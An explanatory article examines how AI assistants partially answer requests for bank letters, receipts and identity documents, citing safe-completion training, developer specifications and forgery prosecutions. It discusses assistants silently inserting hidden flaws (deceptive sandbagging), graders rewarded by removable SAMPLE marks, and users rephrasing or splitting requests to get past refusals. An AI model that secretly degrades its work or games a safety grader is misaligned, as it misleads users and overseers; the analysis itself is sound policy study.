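# Partial answers to requests for letterheads and forms: SAMPLE marks, placeholder logos, generic layouts and dummy numbers

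## What is a partial answer to a request for a letterhead or form?

People ask AI assistants for documents that normally come from somebody else, such as a bank's letter, a court form, a university certificate or a shop's receipt. The body whose authority such a document carries is its *issuer*. An assistant can refuse the request, produce the whole document, or choose *partial compliance*, which means giving part of what the person asked for and withholding or altering the part that looks risky. For example, it might use a layout that belongs to no real bank, put SAMPLE across the page, leave the seal off a certificate, or give a form a reference number that belongs to nobody. This is meant to give an honest person something to learn from or fill in while giving a forger less. Whether an omission or change is worth making depends on how much it hinders a forger, how easily the forger can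 undo it, and what the honest person loses.

Suppose someone asks for a letter on a named bank's letterhead confirming that they hold a certain balance. Such letters have an ordinary use in immigration applications. According to the Government of Canada's *Proof of funds* page, applicants to two skilled-worker programmes must get an official letter from every bank where they have an account. It must be on the bank's letterhead and give the bank's address, telephone number and email, the applicant's name and debts, and each account's number, opening date, current balance and average balance over the past six months. A full imitation would include all of that under the bank's real logo, with a signature at the foot.

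*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) sorts language models' answers to ambiguous requests into four modes, which fit the bank letter well. An assistant may refuse. It may stay on the topic but keep to generalities, explaining what a balance letter usually contains and who signs it. It may turn the request into a safer task and do that task properly, for example by drafting an email in which the customer asks the bank for the letter, or by laying out a blank letter for the bank to complete. Or it may answer directly and produce the letter, including the logo. Partial compliance covers the second and third modes, and the training method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) also steers models toward them.

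Four modes are too coarse for documents, though. Two assistants may both offer a "safer" letter, but one may have the bank's own colours and a plausible account number while the other has neither. Comparing the letters requires looking at the individual measures used in each.

### The measures between refusal and imitation

An *issuer-neutral layout* is a layout for the requested kind of document that doesn't copy any real issuer's design. Governments publish them. The Government of Québec's *Sample of a Bank Letter*, meant for the families of foreign students, has the words "(on Bank letterhead)" at the top, followed by the full text of a certificate with blanks for the bank's name, the client's name, the balance and its currency. It leaves out any particular bank's typeface, colours and address block arrangement, but includes the complete sentence in which the bank vouches for the client's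 ability to pay.

A *placeholder logo* is an empty box or an invented emblem used in place of the issuer's logo, which would let a reader recognise the bank. An assistant can use a placeholder logo without an issuer-neutral layout, by putting it into an otherwise faithful copy of a bank's stationery. An empty box leaves the page visibly unfinished, whereas an invented emblem makes it look like a finished letter from a bank that does not exist.

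A *specimen mark* is a visible word such as SAMPLE or SPECIMEN placed across a document to show that it is not valid. The European Central Bank's *Images and reproduction rules*, which cover how the public may reproduce euro notes, specify the mark for digital images. The word "specimen" must run diagonally across the note in bold Arial letters that contrast with the note's main colour. It must be at least 75% as long as the image, and its height must be at least 15% of the image's width. Such a mark removes nothing from the page except what its letters cover, but it denies a forger a clean copy.

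A written disclaimer is loosely related to a partial answer. York University's *Proof of Funds and Financial Support* (2024), a model letter for students to explain their finances to a visa officer, opens with "FOR INFORMATION PURPOSES ONLY. NOT A LEGAL DOCUMENT." The notice appears above the letter and doesn't cover any of its text.

A partial answer with an *omitted seal or signature* lacks the mark that shows someone at the issuer approved the document. In the Québec sample, the lines for the signatory's name, function and signature are empty. This may not matter to an honest user, since the bank would fill them in anyway.

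A *dummy number* is a reference, account or identity number chosen so that it belongs to nobody. It won't match the issuer's records, but unlike a blank, it shows the reader what the finished page looks like, including how long the number is and how its digits are grouped. A row of zeros is obviously a dummy, while one in the correct format looks real until someone looks it up. Templates can also use example people, as York's does with a student named Heidi Pops, who has a date of birth.

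Assistants can combine these measures. The Québec page, for example, has a neutral layout, a note in place of the logo, no signature at the bottom and the word "sample" in its title.

### What the recipient can check

How much these measures hinder a forger depends on the person who receives the document and has to decide whether to believe it. *Guidance on examining identity documents (accessible)*, from the UK's National Document Fraud Unit, uses *counterfeit* for a complete reproduction made from scratch and *forgery* for a genuine document that someone has unlawfully altered. A bank letter that an assistant creates from scratch would be a counterfeit in this strict sense, though people ordinarily call its maker a forger too. The guidance also uses *pseudo* or *fantasy document* for something that looks like a passport or identity card but comes from no recognised authority. The letter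 with the invented emblem is a similar but more modest case.

Another British body, the Office for Digital Identities and Attributes, scores both the strength of a piece of evidence and the thoroughness of the check from 1 to 4 in *How to check someone's identity (1.0) pre-release* (2026). The final version, *How to check someone's identity (1.0)* (2026), was out by June. For a check to score 1, the checker confirms only that the evidence appears genuine: the spelling and fonts are right, the layout and any logos "look the way they should", and an address in the body of a letter matches the one at the top. For a score of 2, the checker makes sure that a physical document has not expired, then either compares its details with the issuer's records (or another authoritative source) or confirms its security features. A score of 3 requires either a valid cryptographic signature or checks of both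 the physical security features and the records. A score of 4 requires all of these, done in person with specialised equipment.

Not every document allows every check, and documents fall roughly into three classes on this account.

*Secured documents*, such as passports and banknotes, have physical or cryptographic protection. The National Document Fraud Unit's list of physical features includes watermarks made by varying the thickness of the paper, raised ink that a finger can feel, ink that changes colour when the page tilts, and paper that stays dull under ultraviolet light. A biometric passport also has a chip with signed data and gets the top strength score. A picture of a passport has none of these protections, and *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) found that image generators imitated the surface of identity documents but not their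 structural or forensic properties. However, the protections only work if the recipient examines the real object. Someone who accepts an emailed scan can't check the watermark, the ink or the chip, and has to judge by whether the picture looks right.

*Issuer-format documents*, such as bank letters and court orders, are recognisable by their issuer's look but have no other protection. The British guide gives a letter from a local authority a strength score of 1, and warns that a validity check on evidence this weak may not be possible. The recipient can contact the issuer, or can check the page's appearance if they know what it should look like. The guide points checkers to registers of official templates for travel and identity documents and driving licences, but names none for bank letters. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates banks in the United States,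 has warned consumers about fictitious letters with the Department of Homeland Security's letterhead at the top and the Treasury's seal at the bottom. A consumer who has never had a letter from either department would presumably not know that this combination is odd.

This is why *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) advises organisations to confirm the underlying record with the issuer through a separate channel, rather than treat logos, seals or reference numbers in an image as proof that they are genuine. Identity standards already tend towards this approach, and the British and US schemes both accept a financial account as evidence without relying on a letterhead to prove it. The British guide counts a current account as strong evidence, with a score of 3, if the customer shows it by presenting a bank card or through open banking, which lets the bank supply the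 data. NIST, the US standards institute, lists a financial account as an example of "fair" evidence, checked by confirming that a digital signature comes from the expected source.

*Free-format documents*, such as a small shop's receipt, a former employer's reference letter and many pay slips, have no fixed look. The recipient can check the sums and whether the shop exists, and can ring the person named at the bottom, but has no house style to compare the page with. A reference letter in an issuer-neutral layout therefore looks like any other reference letter.

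### How much a template helps a forger

A *template* is a reusable layout with places for names, dates and other details. Its *forgery usefulness* consists of the work it saves a forger and the chance that the recipient accepts the result. The work saved depends on what the forger would have done otherwise. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its assistant Claude should behave, lists this "counterfactual impact" among the factors that affect how much weight a possible harm deserves. If a web search would turn up a similar layout, the assistant's version saves the forger only the extra work that using the one from the web would have taken.

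*Removal cost* is the time and skill that a forger needs to undo a protective measure. An example with invented figures, purely for illustration, shows how it relates to the saving. A forger needs 60 minutes to make a passable bank letter from an empty page, and 10 minutes to make one from a template, so the template saves 50 minutes. The assistant has put a specimen mark across the template, and the forger needs 2 minutes to get rid of it. Then

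share of the saving cancelled = removal cost ÷ time saved = 2 ÷ 50 = 4%.

The forger still saves 48 minutes. If the forger cleans the template once and uses it for ten letters, removing the mark takes 2 of the 500 minutes saved, and the share falls to 0.4%. A mark that took 50 minutes to remove would cancel the whole saving, and making it harder to remove would add nothing, because the forger could start from an empty page instead. These figures don't account for differences in skill, and a job that takes two minutes for somebody used to an image editor may take somebody else an afternoon, or mean paying a person who knows how.

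A measure that the forger cannot undo can reduce the chance of acceptance, but it adds no removal time to the formula. Say the letter has a dummy account number, and the forger has no way to find one that matches the bank's records. The template still saves 50 minutes. Suppose, again only for illustration, that recipients would accept 40 in 100 of these letters with a matching number, but only 10 in 100 with the dummy because some of them ring the bank. The forger now has to make ten letters for each success instead of two and a half. At 10 minutes a letter, the work per accepted letter rises from 25 minutes to 100, and every rejected letter is a chance to get caught. If nobody rings the bank, the dummy number changes nothing.

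Some measures fall between these cases. A missing logo can't be recovered from the file, but the forger may find it elsewhere, and undoing the measure then takes as long as finding the logo and fitting it in. One rule may also combine measures of different kinds. The ECB requires the word "specimen" on digital images of its notes and limits the images to 72 dots per inch at full size. Somebody might try to paint out the word, but they couldn't recover the note's fine detail from the file because it was never there.

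### Who asks

Many people want such documents for honest reasons. A visa applicant wants to show the bank what the letter must contain. A new business needs its own letterhead and receipt. Trainers need examples for a class on spotting fraud, film crews need props, and programmers need pages to test software that reads documents.

Others want them to deceive a lender, a landlord or a stranger. Martin (2026), in *Nearly one in five Australians say they used AI on loan documents*, reported on a survey of 1,018 people in which respondents had most often used AI to alter bank statements, employment documents and payslips. The letters in the OCC's warning told consumers that the regulator was holding money for them until they paid a fee for a "Clearance Certificate". People were forging letters similar to balance letters long before AI assistants existed. The International Chamber of Commerce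 (ICC, 2007) alerted banks to a false proof-of-funds letter for $200 billion, supposedly from the Beijing office of a major Chinese bank.

The wording of a request often doesn't show how the person will use the document. Anthropic notes that Claude typically cannot verify what users say about themselves, and suggests imagining the same message sent by 1,000 different users, so that the reply becomes a policy towards all of them. If 1,000 people ask for a balance letter on a bank's letterhead, they all get the same file, though some plan to take it to their bank as a model and others plan to send it to a landlord as the real thing.

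## Why would an assistant give a partial answer instead of refusing or complying?

The owner of a new café and a man who wants to claim back money he never spent can ask for a receipt layout in the same words. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) notes that an assistant also rarely knows what safeguards exist outside the model. For instance, it can't tell whether a landlord who receives a bank letter will call the bank.

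Asking why the user wants the document doesn't help much, because a fraudster can claim to own a café. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, prohibits them from asking about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. The assistant can go by the wording of the request, or it can try to give a partial answer that would be acceptable whether the user is a café owner or a fraudster.

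### How safe-completion training works

OpenAI trained its earlier models to answer a request in full if it seemed safe and refuse it if it didn't. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* shows the weakness of this approach with two prompts about igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. Both ask for the same technical details, but one reads like an engineering exercise and the other bluntly asks how to do it. OpenAI's o3, which was trained this way, answered the first in full and refused the second, so anyone who wanted the details only had to find the right phrasing. Similarly, "Fake a letter from my bank" and "draft a balance confirmation on my bank's letterhead" ask for much the same document, but only the first says it is fake.

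Safe-completion training bases the safety judgement on the answer rather than the request. It begins with a supervised stage, in which the model learns from examples. The researchers made these by giving a reasoning model each request and the written policy for that kind of content, telling it to consult the policy, and recording its reasoning and answer. Another model, which also had the policy, filtered out the unsafe answers. The model in training learned to produce the recorded reasoning and answer from the request alone, so it had to learn the policy itself. The examples showed it when to answer in full, when to give general guidance without operational detail, and when to decline with a short reason and a constructive alternative.

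In the reinforcement stage the model writes its own answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kind that score well. Under refusal training, the score depended on whether the model had correctly refused. The new method multiplies two scores, each between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety.

An answer that fully follows the policy gets 1 for safety, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and a minor or borderline violation gets a score in between. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well or offering a useful alternative.

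With made-up scores for the bank letter, a full imitation might get 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, which multiply to a reward of 0.09. A flat refusal might get 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.10. A blank layout for the bank to complete might get 0.6 and 0.9, for a reward of 0.54, so training would push the model towards it. Because the scores are multiplied, an answer with a safety score of zero gets no reward, however helpful it is.

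OpenAI also changed the policy behind the safety score. The old test for illicit activity was whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new test is whether the response would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", which is close to testing whether it would be useful for forgery. The assistant should still refuse a user who states a plan to do harm, even if the request is for general information that the policy otherwise allows. It should therefore refuse someone who says the letter is for deceiving a landlord, while someone who has the same plan but doesn't mention it gets the blank layout.

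### What the tests found

The researchers tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, more than half of them about illicit activity. An AI grader sorted the prompts by apparent intent. One category, "dual-use", covered prompts that looked legitimate but could serve a harmful purpose. Each model answered every prompt four times. The grader marked each answer safe or unsafe, then rated the safe ones from 1 to 4 for helpfulness. One comparison used two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. The other compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, a newer model that had safe-completion training but differed from o3 in many other ways.

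| Change with safe-completion training | Benign prompts | Dual-use prompts | Malicious prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, experimental pair | about the same | higher | about the same |
| Helpfulness, experimental pair | slightly higher | slightly higher | more than 1 point higher |
| Safety, o3 to GPT-5 Thinking | higher | 9 percentage points higher | 10 percentage points higher |
| Helpfulness, o3 to GPT-5 Thinking | higher | higher | higher |

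The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts means less than its size suggests, because a model can gain a full point by replacing refusals with safety advice. The grader's scale assigns 1 to a flat refusal and 2 to an answer that only explains the risks. Most requests for receipts and letters would presumably count as benign or dual-use. On those kinds of prompts, the cleaner experiment found a small gain in helpfulness, and answers to the dual-use prompts were also safer.

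The paper also reports how harmful the unsafe answers were. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. That share can fall if a model produces more mild failures and just as many serious ones, but GPT-5 Thinking was also safer overall on these prompts, which rules that out. This explanation is harder to rule out for the experimental pair, because the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than its counterpart on malicious prompts about illicit activity, and the researchers think the additional failures were probably mild.

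Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared answers to 2,000 of the prompts. For the experimental pair, they judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's, and found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5 Thinking did about as well against o3. Neither is a current ChatGPT model. OpenAI retired GPT-5 Thinking from ChatGPT in February 2026 and scheduled o3's retirement for August, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

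The paper breaks its results down into illicit activity, erotic content, hate and sensitive information, and gives no separate figure for forged or official-looking documents. Some of the 9,000 prompts may well have asked for such documents, but the results don't show how the models handled those requests.

The case for judging the answer instead of the request also applies to documents, since rewording a request doesn't change what a forger can do with the resulting page. But a partial answer may not reduce severity for documents as it does for pyrotechnics. An answer about pyrotechnics divides fairly cleanly into a harmless overview and dangerous specifics, and someone with only the overview can't build anything. In a bank letter, the general part (the wording and the order of the items) is most of what the recipient reads, and a forger can get a specific such as the logo from the bank's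 website. Even a plain balance letter is already a document that a careless landlord might accept.

### What developers have written down

In OpenAI's specification, the example closest to a forged document is a user asking how to replicate a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. In the approved reply, the assistant declines and, rather than supplying a deliberately flawed signature, offers information on appealing the insurer's decision, finding a patient advocate or approaching the hospital's billing department. A bare "Sorry, I can't help with that" counts as a violation. The example illustrates the rule that when someone wants prohibited help with a permissible goal, the assistant should withhold that help and suggest other ways to reach the goal.

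When information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the same specification calls for neutral facts without detailed steps. If intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the assistant should assume good intentions and comply. A request for a balance letter could fall under any of these rules, depending on whether it looks more like a forged signature or ordinary writing.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a pamphlet to recruit young people to a terrorist group, and the assistant writes it after saying that it doesn't endorse the group. OpenAI labels this reply a violation because the content is disallowed "even with a disclaimer". The pamphlet is as usable with the disclaimer as without it. By the same reasoning, a SAMPLE mark would count in a template's favour only to the extent that it makes the template harder to use.

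For the rest, OpenAI relies on its usage policies, which prohibit scamming and allow it to act against a user's account. It considers this kind of misuse hard to prevent through the model's behaviour because it depends on what people do with the content afterwards. The version of the specification described here dates from October 2025. OpenAI has revised it at least twice since, adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026. Its notes on the two revisions don't mention any change to the rules on illicit requests.

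Anthropic's constitution asks Claude, when it helps with all or part of a task, either to do its best or to make clear where it is falling short. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes this passage with approval. The constitution rules out "deceptively sandbagging", which means giving a worse answer on purpose while implying that it is the best Claude can do. Claude doesn't have to explain why it has declined something, but it must make clear that it has. Anthropic adds that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution, so the rule may not apply to all of its models.

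Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) sets rules for users, not the model. It bans "frauds, scams, or other deceptive actions" and, separately, impersonating an individual to deceive. A fake bank letter would come under fraud, as a bank isn't an individual. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, which could cover a film prop or a class on spotting forgeries. The policy has no rule on partial help or on telling users that the model has withheld something. Google enforces the policy by using automated systems and human review to look for misuse, according to its help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*.

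All of these documents describe what the companies want, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully match its specification.

### The arguments for and against

A little algebra helps to locate the disagreement. Let H be the total benefit that honest users would get from the full document and F the total harm that forgers would do with it, both measured against what would happen if the assistant refused. A forger who would have found an equally good template elsewhere therefore adds nothing to F. Suppose a partial answer keeps a share *a* of the benefit and a share *b* of the harm. The three options are then worth:

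- refusing: 0
- complying: H − F
- answering in part: *a*H − *b*F

The partial answer is better than refusing if H/F is above *b*/*a*, and better than complying if H/F is below (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*). Both can be true only if *a* is larger than *b*. If a neutral layout keeps 80% of the benefit and 40% of the harm, it is the best choice whenever H/F is between 0.5 and 3. If it keeps 80% of the benefit and 90% of the harm, it is never the best choice, and the assistant should either provide the whole document or refuse.

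Supporters of partial answers can point out that *a* is often high. An honest visa applicant has little use for an imitation of the bank's logo, because only the bank can issue a valid letter, and it will use its own paper. The café owner can put her own name on her receipts. The best objection is that other honest users want realism. A trainer who teaches bank staff to spot forgeries may get little more from a neutral layout than from a refusal. A convincing letterhead for an invented bank would suit a film crew, and perhaps a programmer testing software, but not a trainer whose class has to learn one particular bank's stationery.

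An assistant that writes the text of a balance letter adds little, because the wording is already easy to find. The Government of Québec publishes a complete text for anyone to copy. This answers the usual objection to partial answers, which is that *b* is high too because a forger who receives a well-worded letter, with the right items in the right order, has only the finishing touches left.

This is a good reply, but it also weakens the case for leaving things out. Banks' logos are public too, so by the same reasoning, withholding them does little to stop a forger. In either case, the assistant's contribution is to assemble scattered pieces into a finished page within seconds. Leaving something out should therefore lower *b* mainly when it leaves the forger with real work to do, or when the missing piece is hard for the forger to get, such as an account number that matches the bank's records.

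Partial answers may also give the developer false assurance. The reward in safe-completion training is only as reliable as the safety score. If the grader passes a bank letter because it has SAMPLE across it, the model will learn to add SAMPLE, and the developer will record fewer unsafe answers even if a forger can remove the word in two minutes.

Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, measured a version of this problem. Their method changes a model's internal activity while it writes, pushing it first towards a refusal and then gradually towards a constructive alternative. They didn't assume that the alternatives were harmless. They had another model check them, and defined a "leakage rate", the share of answers with an alternative that turned out to be unsafe. This gives

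share of answers with a safe alternative = share with any alternative × (1 − leakage rate).

If 80% of answers offered an alternative and a quarter of those leaked, only 60% of answers would contain a safe alternative. A similar check would be useful for documents, but it would require knowing how much work a forger still had to do, which can't be determined from the page alone.

Refusals can give a developer false assurance too. When o3 refused the blunt pyrotechnics prompt, a count of correct refusals would have recorded a success, even though anyone could get the same details by phrasing the question as an exercise. The risk of false assurance is therefore a reason to test partial answers properly, but not much of a reason to prefer refusals.

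A forger might also split the request into harmless-looking parts, getting a neutral layout in one conversation and the missing pieces in others. Safe-completion training wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because both of its scores depend on a single prompt and the final response to it. Refusal training has the same weakness, since it also works on one request at a time, and a request for a plain receipt layout would pass. An assistant could stop splitting by refusal alone only if it refused every piece, including the one the café owner needs.

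A better defence is to withhold certain pieces in every conversation. If an assistant never reproduces a real issuer's seal, the order of the requests makes no difference. Under a comparable OpenAI rule, models may translate or reformat restricted material that users provide, but they shouldn't create or infer the missing parts. Applied to templates, this rule would stop an assistant from completing a document it had earlier left incomplete on purpose. Account monitoring may also detect a series of related requests, unless the forger spreads them over several companies' assistants. Splitting a request does the most damage when the missing piece is harmless in itself, such as a date or a customer's name, because no assistant could sensibly refuse to supply it.

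### Must the assistant say what it left out?

An assistant could also weaken a template without telling anyone. It could choose a slightly wrong typeface, invent a reference number that looks real, or drop an item that the bank always includes. The argument for doing this secretly is that a forger who doesn't know about the flaws will send the letter without fixing them, whereas disclosing them would tell the forger what to fix.

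A flaw that the assistant hides from forgers is also hidden from honest users. For example, Canadian immigration officials want to see the average balance of each account over the past six months. If the assistant silently leaves that line out of a model letter, the applicant's bank may fill in the letter as it stands, and the applicant will then submit one that doesn't meet the requirements. The applicant has no reason to suspect the template, whereas a forger has a strong motive to compare it with a genuine letter. Silent flaws are therefore likely to mislead the people who trust the assistant more often than the people it is trying to stop.

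OpenAI has a similar rule. By default, its models shouldn't lie by omission, which it defines as deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. It considers refusing to answer better than lying by omission. In one harmless example, a developer has told the assistant to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The assistant should say that it can't answer in miles and then give the figure in kilometres. Giving the kilometres without comment counts as misleading, even though the user can see the unit. A wrong typeface or an invented reference number is much harder to notice, and Anthropic's rule against deceptive sandbagging would also forbid including one without telling the user.

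OpenAI makes an exception when a straight answer would reveal dangerous information. The assistant may then respond as if it didn't have that information. OpenAI's example is a user who probes whether certain chemicals combine into a weapon, where even a refusal would confirm the guess. Document templates seldom raise this problem, because a note that a letter has no seal only tells users what they can already see.

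When an assistant leaves something out, it can follow OpenAI's rule for material omitted for legal reasons, which requires it to state what type of information is missing and why, without giving the information itself. For the bank letter, it could say in one sentence that the account number is a dummy, the logo is missing, and the bank has to issue the final version. Anthropic would let Claude leave out the reason. Either way, the applicant needs to know which parts not to rely on, so a vague remark that the letter "may be incomplete" isn't enough.

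How much this disclosure helps a forger depends on the measure. Saying that a number is a dummy doesn't supply a real one, and a specimen mark or an empty logo box is obvious anyway. But telling a forger that the typeface is wrong undoes most of the benefit of changing it. If a measure works only while the user is unaware of it, honest users can't protect themselves against it either, and it's hard to see how an assistant could use it under either company's rules.

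The person who receives a document doesn't see the chat that produced it. OpenAI's default against misleading people covers third parties as well as users, but invented material doesn't count as a lie when nobody expects the truth, as with made-up statistics for a satirical article. A letter for a film would presumably not count either, although someone could later send the same file to a landlord. A note in the chat can keep a rental applicant from relying on a dummy number, but any warning for the landlord has to be on the page itself, where a forger can try to remove it.

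## Do generic layouts, placeholder logos and missing seals make forgery harder?

Leaving out a logo hinders a forger only if the recipient would notice the gap and the forger can't easily fill it. A landlord who has never seen a letter from a given bank may not notice that the logo is missing. If the landlord knows what the bank's letters look like, the forger can copy the logo from the bank's website. The effect of an omission therefore depends on what is missing and on the kind of document.

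### What each part of a document contributes

Layouts, logos and seals mainly matter to a recipient who judges the page by eye instead of checking with the issuer.

| Part of the document | What a recipient can learn from it | What a forger needs to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Whether the page resembles others from the same issuer | A genuine example and some patience |
| Logo | Which issuer the page is supposed to come from | A copy from a public source |
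| Seal | On paper, whether somebody stamped or embossed the page; in a scan, only what the seal looks like | Little for a scan, more for paper |
| Signature | Whether a particular person signed, if the recipient knows the signature | Any plausible signature, if the recipient doesn't |
| Wording | What the issuer is vouching for | A published sample |
| Signs of a paper original, such as creases and shadows | That somebody photographed a real sheet of paper | A sheet of paper, or a picture of one |

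The signature is the easiest part for a forger to add back. Few landlords have a branch manager's signature on file, so almost any signature will do. Leaving it off is still sensible because it doesn't inconvenience the honest customer and it keeps the assistant from imitating a particular person's signature.

A missing seal matters more on paper than on a screen. Someone holding a certificate can feel whether the seal is embossed, but a scan shows only an image of the seal, which a forger can copy from another scan. Even the fictitious letters in the OCC's warning had a seal.

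An empty box is a better placeholder logo than an invented emblem for anyone worried about forgery, although neither copies a real bank. The forger has to fill or remove the box before sending the letter, whereas a letter with an invented emblem is ready to send. A recipient who looks up the bank will find nothing, but one who doesn't may accept the letter.

### Secured documents

Image generators can draw something that looks like a passport, and Vinogradov examined whether it would convince someone who knows how real passports are made. The study used publicly available models without further training, as a forger with little technical skill might. In one experiment, the models drew identity documents from a written description. In others, they edited a picture of a document by placing it against a realistic background, changing the portrait or adding text. Vinogradov then inspected the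 results for signs of real printing, engraving and materials.

The documents the models drew from a description were poor. Some had unreadable lettering, many looked too clean and flat, and requests for a Californian driving licence repeatedly produced images containing bears. Starting from an existing picture gave the models a plausible layout, but they smoothed away fine background patterns, distorted tiny letters and altered areas outside the part they had to edit. Their imitations of laser-engraved portraits looked more like grey digital photographs.

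In this qualitative study, Vinogradov chose examples to illustrate typical faults, but didn't count how many images would pass or measure how often verification companies would accept them. Some experiments used private identity documents that the paper couldn't reproduce, so readers can't judge those results. The study supports the claim that an expert with a good view of the document would spot the fakes, but it can't show how often a bank's online check would catch them.

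The findings about lettering are likely to go out of date first. Wu and colleagues, whose review covers the period up to 1 October 2026, list newer image models from OpenAI, Google, xAI, Alibaba and ByteDance. The developers advertise features such as multilingual text, detailed page layouts and edits to a single region of an image. These are product descriptions, not test results, but in April 2026 two Chinese news outlets used conversational prompts to replace portraits, names and dates in pictures of identity documents.

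Many recipients see only a picture of the document anyway. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges often let customers prove their identity with a scan or photograph, according to *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. Vinogradov warns that blur, compression and poor light hide the faults that reveal a fake. One remedy in the paper, from Singapore's financial regulator, is to ask for a short video of the customer tilting the document, so the checker can see how the hologram changes.

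People do open bank accounts with falsified photos. Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026), a Dutch news item, reports that in June 2026 an Amsterdam court sentenced a man to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, after he opened 47 accounts at ABN AMRO in other people's names. According to the headline, he falsified photos to do it.

### What the underground services sold

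OnlyFake was a website that sold pictures of false passports, driving licences and other identity documents. It advertised its use of "neural networks", but Vinogradov suspected that it relied mainly on templates made from real documents and used AI for details such as portraits and backgrounds. Its founder, Yuriy Nazarenko, has since given a similar account. According to *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026), he began by editing scans by hand, and a good fake could take him up to a week. He then made templates, which were faster, and built a site that filled in each customer's details automatically. He added generative AI later.

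VerifTools, another such service, seems to have worked similarly. Vinogradov found that its public samples used a fixed set of templates and a few backgrounds, and that the files contained traces of ordinary image-editing software. Other sellers let customers fill in the templates themselves. Prosecutors have charged a man from Dhaka with running marketplaces that sold digital templates of passports, driving licences and social security cards, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Montana, in *Man Charged with Operating Online Marketplaces Selling Fraudulent Montana Driver’s Licenses*. People were already selling identity templates online around 2000, before image generators existed.

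Most of the work in forging a passport is evidently in reproducing the real design. If an assistant draws a passport for an imaginary country in invented colours, it gives a forger no help with that work, and a recipient can look up what real passports look like. Withholding the issuer's design therefore removes most of a passport template's usefulness for forgery, at least compared with supplying it.

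The forger can still buy the design. OnlyFake charged about $15 for a document, Cox reports. VerifTools customers paid about $1.47 million for 236,002 images linked to the United States, or roughly $6 each, according to Help Net Security's *Seized VerifTools servers expose 915,655 fake IDs, 8 arrested*. At those prices, an assistant that declines to copy a passport withholds very little that a forger couldn't already buy. Declining does keep the forger from getting the image for free and without dealing with a criminal marketplace whose customer records may end up with the police.

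The FBI had been investigating VerifTools, a marketplace for fraudulent identity documents, since August 2022, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Mexico, in *U.S. Government Seizes Online Marketplaces Selling Fraudulent Identity Documents*. On 27 August 2025 Dutch police, working with the FBI, took the site down and seized its servers. Biometric Update reported that the unknown operators then announced on Telegram that they had relaunched it at a new address. The police still had the data, which covered 636,847 registered users and 915,655 documents generated between May 2023 and August 2025, more than 30,000 a month. In April 2026 Dutch police arrested eight men suspected of using the service and ordered nine more suspects to report, including two girls aged 15 and 16.

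The OnlyFake prosecution has finished. Romania extradited Nazarenko in September 2025, and he pleaded guilty in New York on 26 February 2026 to conspiring to commit fraud in connection with identification documents. He faced up to 15 years in prison and agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. Prosecutors said the site had generated at least about 10,000 documents, but $1.2 million would be the price of 80,000 documents at $15 each, so the real number may be much higher. Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail* reports that in June the judge found the year he had already spent in jail to be enough punishment. By November he was free and living in Asia.

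In October 2026, Dutch prosecutors accused two men from Groningen of large-scale fraud and of using AI to make false identity documents, according to Drimble's *OM beschuldigt duo van het maken van valse identiteitsbewijzen met AI* (2026).

### Issuer-format documents

The case for withholding a bank's letter design seems strong, because recipients judge a bank letter largely by its look. A letting agent who sees several letters a month from the same bank would probably notice one in the wrong typeface with an empty box in the corner.

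However, the logo is public, and every customer who asks for a letter receives the rest of the design. Wu and colleagues point out that image generators with web search can put an organisation's real branding into an invented scene. Some newer generators are open-weight, so people can run them on their own computers, beyond the reach of any company's moderation. The cases in the review include a false poster announcing an executive's appointment and a forged statement about a company's dissolution.

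On 3 July 2026 a court in The Hague convicted a man of repeatedly defrauding ING Bank and of forging invoices using two companies' letterhead without their permission, according to Drimble's *Veroordeling tot gevangenisstraf voor oplichting van een bank en valsheid in geschrift* (2026). He evidently thought the real letterhead was worth having, which is a reason for an assistant not to supply it. But he also managed to get it, so an assistant's refusal to reproduce a letterhead hinders only forgers who can't or won't get it another way.

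Many people who falsify documents, including respondents to the Australian survey that Martin reported, alter existing ones and don't need a template. Someone who changes the balance on their own statement already has the right logo, typeface and layout, so what an assistant leaves out of a blank template doesn't affect them. A rule against altering uploaded documents might affect them, and developers could adopt one regardless of what they decide about letterheads.

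Leaving the design out of a bank letter removes most of its value to a forger only when the forger has no genuine letter and little skill with an image editor, and the recipient knows what the bank's letters look like. The omission makes less difference as each of those conditions fails.

If an assistant is going to leave out only the logo or only the layout, it should leave out the layout, which is probably harder to reproduce. The logo is one small picture that the bank itself publishes. To reproduce the typefaces, spacing, colours, position of the address block and small print, a forger has to compare the page with a genuine letter and adjust it. A bank letter is much simpler than a passport, so this wouldn't take a week, but it would probably take longer than copying a logo. An assistant that puts an empty logo box into an otherwise faithful copy of the letterhead has therefore done most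 of the forger's work.

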